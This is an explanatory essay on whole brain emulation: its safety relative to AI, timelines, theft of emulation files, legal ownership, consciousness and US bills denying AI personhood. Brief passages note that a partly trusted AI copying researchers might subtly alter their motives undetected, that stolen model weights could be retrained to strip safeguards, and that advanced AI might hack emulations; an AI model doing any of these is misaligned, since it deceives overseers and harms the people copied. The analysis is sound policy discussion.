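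Some people hope the first transition would be slow, because emulations would be faster and more numerous people rather than a new kind of mind. *Superintelligence 27* includes doubts about this. Emulation could arrive abruptly, for the reasons Sandberg gave. A slow transition would give people more time to respond, but it would also let more groups catch up, and Bostrom thinks a world with several competing powers would be worse.

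An attempt at emulation might also produce brain-inspired AI instead. Bostrom considers this the least safe route to human-level AI, because the result would be messier than a designed system and would lack the complete motives of a person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that brain-inspired AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and that *r* is 10 per cent, so the path through emulation carries 14.5 per cent. If *s* is the chance that a push for emulation reaches a faithful one first, the push is worthwhile only if

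14.5% × s + 30% × (1 − s) < 20%

which requires *s* to be above about 65 per cent. Bostrom accordingly finds the case for promoting emulation stronger for people who worry less about brain-inspired AI and doubt that humans could control advanced AI without help. It is also stronger if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.

### Could emulation research speed up AI?

Salamon saw this problem too. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three also help people build brain-inspired AI. She left open whether emulation or brain-inspired AI would gain more.

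A forum post from 2026 argues that research aimed at human emulation does net harm. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be very helpful, because the emulated person could become more intelligent and perhaps prevent an AI catastrophe. But researchers would learn to emulate parts of a brain long before they could emulate all of it, and AI developers would take whatever was useful. The author expects the work to be harmful between about 5 and 95 per cent of the way to completion, and thinks most projects would stall in that range.

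Supporters of emulation who want emulated people to protect us from AI must think a human brain can do something important that AI can't. But a partial brain model with that ability would then be valuable to an AI company, which wouldn't need the memories or kindness that made the original person trustworthy.

The post's author also worries that builders will fill gaps in their data by training the model until it works, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. Training can find a method that works but differs from the one the human brain uses. An emulation made this way might match its donor for 30 seconds, then learn in a less and less human way. Leaving out learning altogether would avoid giving AI companies the brain's learning method, but an emulated person who can function for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model. The author doubts that a project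 this large could keep its results secret, and says the company Flourish already has $500 million and a neuroscientist who wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

The most detailed reply accepts the argument against projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. It argues that the cortex learns by a fairly uniform method that thousands of studies have already examined, and that a map, being a snapshot, would add little about how learning happens. A map would be more useful for studying innate drives such as loneliness and compassion, which depend on a few thousand very different groups of neurons in places like the hypothalamus. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, a pace at which the work would take centuries. Knowing how compassion works might help people design an AI that has it. The post's author answers that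 a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that publishing it would make partial emulations easier to build.

Another commenter pointed out that engineers can record every activation in a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks, so a scanned mouse brain probably wouldn't give them one either. The author replied that an AI company could enlarge the mouse's cortex and train it without a theory. Someone else objected to the happy ending because an emulated person who became vastly more intelligent would have enormous power over everyone else.

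Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, were more reassuring at the 2019 workshop, concluding that findings from emulation research may not help AI research much. Wiley explains that builders must reproduce the low-level workings of neurons but don't necessarily need to understand the algorithms those neurons carry out. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also spoke there, thought emulation would be a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineers would do better to design such an AI.

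Sandberg and Koene's argument works better for wiring than for learning. A human emulation that can learn needs the brain's update rules, and AI developers would be very interested in rules that let a person learn from a few examples. So far, though, whole-brain models of worms and flies have given AI developers little they needed. The post's author attributes this to slow progress in neuroscience, which may be right, but it means nobody can yet check how much a better partial emulation would help. A rough estimate in the 2026 memo is that $100 million spent on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. If that is roughly right, current emulation projects are too small to do much harm by speeding up AI.

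### Which will come first?

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AI. The memo's author thinks emulation almost certainly won't arrive first, and expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The median date for human emulation in Sandberg's model was 2064.

Advanced AI could speed up the development of brain emulation, but not make it immediate. It might take over the tracing, the proofreading and the design of experiments, but growing neurons for experiments and preparing a brain's tissue would still take weeks or months. A careful team would also want to succeed in emulating mice before destroying a human brain. Most of these steps have to happen in order. The memo's very optimistic estimate is six months in total, with about $10 billion of equipment, and its more realistic estimate is over a year.

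There would also be few emulations at first. The memo cites a forecast of 40 million H100-class chips in the world at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If each emulation needs 40,000 chips, 1 per cent of that supply would run ten emulations in 2026 and 25 in 2027. Those 40,000 chips could instead run 2,500 to 5,000 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needs 8 to 16. When Koene asked whether emulation could help people keep up with AI, Tallinn compared it to helping horses compete with cars.

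A few emulations might still be useful for a job that required a trustworthy human, but the same people could do that job while alive, with AI tools and without having their brains sliced for scanning. Copies would be better only if the job needed more work from one particular person than they could do in a normal working life. The memo also considers keeping an emulation as a reference for human values, but notes that researchers can interview living people and that language models have already learned much about values from human writing.

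The author finds one situation in which earlier spending on emulation might matter. Governments would have to agree to stop developing more powerful AI, and the pause would have to last just long enough for the earlier research to make a difference. If the chance that the pause collapses is *h* per month, and building emulations takes *T* months, research that saves Δ months makes that difference with a probability of about

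Δ × h × e^(−hT)

which is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. The memo assumes that *T* is 12 months and that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months. This gives 0.9 per cent at best, which the author lowers to 0.3 per cent because the pause probably wouldn't have the ideal length. There is then a 1 per cent chance that the world agrees to a pause and emulations turn out to be useful, and in that case having them in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

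0.3% × 1% × 10% = 3 in a million

These inputs are mostly guesses, and the result depends heavily on the 0.3 months. If a much larger programme cut the building time from 12 months to six, the chance of making the difference would be

e^(−0.5) − e^(−1) ≈ 24 per cent

at the same rate of collapse. The memo puts current spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Its author agrees that funding on the scale of AI's would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but doubts that anyone will provide it, and expects AI to redo most of the earlier intellectual work anyway. The best case for paying early is for work that AI can't hurry later, such as growing neurons or following animals for months to see how they learn.

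Salamon mentions another possible order, in which a partly controlled AI builds the emulations, which then help build a more advanced AI. This fits the likely timing better. However, people would have to rely on a partly trusted AI to copy their colleagues faithfully, and a subtle change to someone's motives would be very hard to detect.

### Hanson's differing descendants

Hanson thinks ems and other AIs raise much the same problem. He regards both as our descendants, and descendants come to differ from their ancestors. Ems would begin with human values, but after thousands of subjective years of competition their values might seem as strange to us as an AI's. On this view, anyone who fears AI because it won't share our values should also fear ems, and perhaps our distant biological descendants.

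He is probably right about the long run, since copying a brain doesn't stop its values from changing later. But Salamon and Shulman's plan only needs a few people to stay trustworthy until they finish a particular piece of research. An accurate emulation would start with the goals of someone its colleagues knew, while a trained AI could have unfamiliar goals from the start. At five times human speed, a four-year project would age the researchers by 20 years, and many people keep their basic loyalties for that long.

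## The stolen emulation: security, ownership and legal standing

Even a trustworthy emulation becomes dangerous if somebody steals it, because whoever runs the file controls what the emulation sees, how long it runs and when it restarts. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) examines which features of the technology could make it catastrophic and which policies might make it safer. Its answer depends largely on whether computers can be secured against attackers.

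### Secure and insecure computers

If owners can keep control of their processors, anyone who wants a thousand emulated workers has to buy or rent enough hardware to run a thousand. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe in that case, because having to pay for hardware limits how fast any group can grow and gives rivals time to notice and respond.

If processing time is easy to steal, a group can expand without paying. A simple model shows how sharply the outcome can change. Suppose that each running copy helps its controllers capture hardware for new copies at a rate *a* per month, and that defenders win hardware back at a rate *d*. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after *t* months is

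N(t) = N₀ e^((a − d)t)

If *a* is smaller than *d*, the stolen copies eventually disappear. If *a* is 1.5 and *d* is 0.5, one copy becomes about 400 in six months. Eckersley and Sandberg think that emulation would probably destabilise geopolitics if processing time were easy to steal. The first government to have emulations might run them as a workforce in its rivals' data centres, and rivals who feared this would have a reason to attack early.

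A stolen emulation would be hard to hide on today's hardware. Nadia, the emulated bridge designer, needs about 50,000 chips, which draw up to 35 megawatts. Her cost would have to fall 2,500-fold to reach $40 an hour. If her energy use fell by the same factor, she would need the equivalent of 20 of today's chips and up to 14 kilowatts, and a thief could run her in a garage. This fits the paper's conclusion that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

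Eckersley and Sandberg suggest more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. A varied first generation would presumably be harder for one copy clan to dominate. But scanning first partly conflicts with the goal of a gradual arrival, which is less likely if neuroscience comes last.

Security also determines whether open research helps. According to Eckersley and Sandberg, publishing the methods and software makes emulation safer if the computers that run emulations are secure. Outsiders can check the code, and no group gets a long secret lead. If the computers are deeply insecure, openness may be more dangerous. In the earlier notation, a thief needs both Nadia's state *x* and the program that applies the rule *f*, and open research makes the program public. But keeping the program secret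 would offer limited protection, since a thief who can take *x* can probably take the program too.

The 2014 paper tentatively favours the hopeful case and recommends open science and free software. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, raises a problem that now looks more serious. If advanced AI exists before emulations do, it might find them easy to hack or enslave. The security of emulations would then depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

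### What a thief could do with Nadia

Suppose a thief copies Nadia's file and runs it elsewhere. Her firm still has its own file, so it may never notice. The thief could sell her engineering work or ask the copy about her clients' plans and her colleagues' private lives. The copy could also impersonate her, and would pass any test based on shared memories.

She might refuse to cooperate, but the thief could restore the file and try again until one attempt worked. She wouldn't remember the earlier attempts, but the thief would know what had already failed.

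Police who seized the thief's computer couldn't show that it held the only stolen copy, or make the thief forget what the emulation had revealed. The firm could change its passwords, but Nadia couldn't change her childhood or easily change what persuades her. The stolen file would become a less accurate guide to her only as she changed over the years.

If the police found 300 copies that had been running for a year, each would have a year of its own memories. Deleting them might amount to 300 killings. Storing them all in full would cost $24 million a month at the prices given earlier, and somebody would still have to decide whether to run them again.

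Stealing a trained AI's weights is just as hard to reverse, and today it would be easier to profit from. Sending two terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours, compared with a year for Nadia. A thief could run the weights on perhaps 8 to 16 chips and retrain them to remove safeguards. Nadia would be harder to retrain and might sabotage the work, but a thief could threaten or deceive her as they could a person.

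The biggest difference is that the Nadia file contains one person's private life and, if emulations are conscious, the emulation is itself a victim of the theft. This difference would be smaller if trained AI also deserved moral consideration. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) warn against both building AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that merits moral consideration. Precautions against the first danger can cause the second. For example, putting copies through thousands of staged temptations is sensible if they are dangerous machines, but the practice is much harder to justify if they are people.

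### Who may copy, pause, delete or sell her

The law could treat an emulation as property, as a person who owns herself, or as something that the original person controls. The table shows what each would ordinarily imply.

| | Property | Owns itself | Controlled by the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may copy it | The owner | The emulation | The original |
| Who may pause it | The owner | The emulation, or a court | The original |
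| Who may delete it | The owner, within any cruelty laws | The emulation | The original |
| Who may sell it | The owner | Nobody, though it can sell its work | The original |
| Who answers for its acts | The owner or user | The emulation | The original, much as an employer answers for staff |
| Whom a thief wrongs | The owner | The emulation and every stolen copy | The original |

Ownership makes it clear whom to sue, but it also makes the emulation vulnerable to its owner. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. *B* is vulnerable to *A* if *B* lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from *A*, and *A* is free to withhold it. An owned emulation depends on its owner in this way for every second of processing time. Small children are nearly as dependent, but they grow up, while an emulation could have an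 adult's mind and remain this vulnerable for its whole existence.

Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, proposes giving emulated people ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, because it is in a sense their body. He also proposes strict privacy rules and suggests that encryption or tamper-resistant hardware might help. These measures would make theft harder, but the law would also need rules for copies. *Copy Rights*, from the fictional world-building project Orion's Arm, describes some options. Each copy could be a separate legal person with an equal claim to the shared property, or the copies could form one legal person, like a corporation that can later split. The law could also give rights only to the group, so that illegally erasing one copy would count only as vandalism.

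If each copy is liable only for its own crimes, a clan could have a spur, a short-lived copy, commit fraud and end before the trial. Holding the whole clan liable would punish copies that split off before the crime and knew nothing about it.

The original person's case for control is strongest when the copy is a chatbot that imitates them. Tech Policy Press argues that if a company makes an AI replica of a person, that person should decide how it is used and whether it is transferred or deleted. If the same rule applied to emulations, Nadia would have power over somebody who also remembers being Nadia. After a destructive scan there would be no living original, so control might pass to her heirs or to whichever copy the law named first.

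These rules also need enforcement. Chomanski doubts that a central authority would protect emulations reliably, since its officials would be as self-interested as the owners. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He proposes that emulations pay competing protection agencies and switch if dissatisfied, or choose between countries that compete for their taxes. The agencies might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use.

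That could help a well-paid emulation, but one on a subsistence wage would have little to spend on protection. A stolen copy couldn't switch agencies, because the thief would control its messages. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign contracts with an agency before the scan. The agency would then have a duty to look for stolen copies, though it might not find them.

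### Is an emulation only a machine?

Owning an emulation would be unobjectionable if it felt nothing. A computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a model of a brain may produce no experience. The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness depends on biological powers of the brain that a program lacks. Chomanski reports a more specific suggestion by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness may depend on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model that left out the relevant physical detail might behave like Nadia without being conscious.

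The usual reply is that modelling some processes also carries them out, as when a program that models an adding machine really adds. If thinking and feeling are more like adding than like rain, an emulation has them too. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, so whatever makes Nadia complain of pain has a counterpart in her emulation. Sceptics have to explain why the emulation wouldn't feel pain too. They can answer that the cause of a complaint and the feeling of pain are different things, and no known experiment would settle the matter.

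In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers whether physics limits how well anyone can predict a human brain. The limit would come from the no-cloning theorem, which says that nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Digital emulations can be copied exactly, so Aaronson suggests that their moral status could differ from ours for reasons that don't depend on consciousness.

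This argument is more convincing for deletion than for suffering. Sandberg told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which a backup replaces a destroyed copy and only recent memories are lost. That seems less bad than an ordinary death. But restoring Nadia wouldn't undo the pain of a copy that a thief had mistreated.

*Value of a Computational Process?* imagines an emulated person who cuts off all contact to enjoy being alone. Turning that person off to reuse the hardware seems wrong even though nobody else would notice. The example assumes that the emulation is a person, so it can't persuade someone who denies that, but it shows that an emulation's value needn't depend on its usefulness to others. *Replication Ethics* (2017) also assumes that emulations are conscious, but still treats the moral weight of identical ones as a problem to be solved.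 If a thief ran the same painful hour on a thousand identical copies, it isn't obvious whether that would be a thousand times as bad as running it once.

### Emulated animals and faulty people

Researchers will have to decide how to treat emulated animals before anyone resolves these arguments. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the real one and treat it accordingly. An experiment too painful to perform on a mouse would then be too painful to perform on its emulation. Science would lose some experiments if this assumption were wrong, but wrongly assuming the opposite could cause suffering on a vast scale, because researchers can run the same emulation thousands of times.

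The principle removes part of the appeal of virtual laboratory animals, though scientists could still replace many living mice with copies of one scan. It also gives an emulated animal no more protection than the real animal has. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep some of the damages. He admits the outsiders would then profit from finding abuse and might want it to happen.

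The first human emulations might have damaged memories, constant confusion or severe distress, and might be unable to explain what was wrong. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's warning that if doctors may not end the life of a person in the same condition, developers may not end the emulation's. Developers could then accumulate "a large number of emulation 'patients'" with little hope of a cure.

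Storing an emulation costs much less than running it, so developers could pause a suffering emulation until someone learned to repair it, an option doctors lack with their patients. Pausing would stop the suffering without destroying the file. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether we would store such an emulation indefinitely. A company could go bankrupt long before a repair existed, so developers would need to set aside money for storage before starting the first emulation.

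### Bills written for chatbots

Several American states have considered laws that would settle an emulation's status without mentioning emulation. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving", which would very probably cover Nadia. Her lawyer couldn't easily avoid the definition by arguing that she is an emulation and not a simulation, because an emulation also meets Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of a simulation.

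Ohio's H.B. 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives lists the bill as in committee. *HB 1769*, a similar bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, states that the law must not consider any AI system conscious or self-aware. A 2022 Idaho bill instead reserves personhood for human beings, according to Fox News. Under that wording, a court would have to decide whether an emulated human counts as a human being.

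The sponsors mainly want to stop people from blaming machines. Cody Maynard, who proposed a ban on AI personhood in Oklahoma, told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He worried that a company might blame its software for a car crash. Ohio's sponsor, Thad Claggett, told News From The States that courts must hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind."

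This reasoning would rightly make the thief responsible for frauds that Nadia's stolen copy was forced to commit, but it would wrongly leave the copy without standing as a victim. The copy also couldn't own property, so Sandberg's proposal that emulations own their hardware would be impossible in Ohio.

New York has already passed a narrower law on chatbots and children, which takes effect in January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) reports that the law covers generative AI that converses in ordinary language and adapts to the user. Such a system must not present itself to a minor as human, alive or capable of emotion, or offer opinions as its own. A court might decide that an emulation isn't generative AI. If it decided that an emulation is, an emulated teacher could not tell her pupils that she had once been a child.

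Some existing laws might help the original Nadia. Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws* includes an Arkansas law that protects people from having their voice or likeness reproduced with AI for commercial use. That could apply if a thief sold video calls with her copy, but a bridge design doesn't reproduce her voice or face. Another Arkansas law generally gives ownership of AI-generated content to whoever instructed the system. If it applied to emulations, the thief could try to claim the copy's drawings.

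Legislators could prevent most of these results by excluding models of particular human brains from their definitions of AI and deciding the status of emulations separately.
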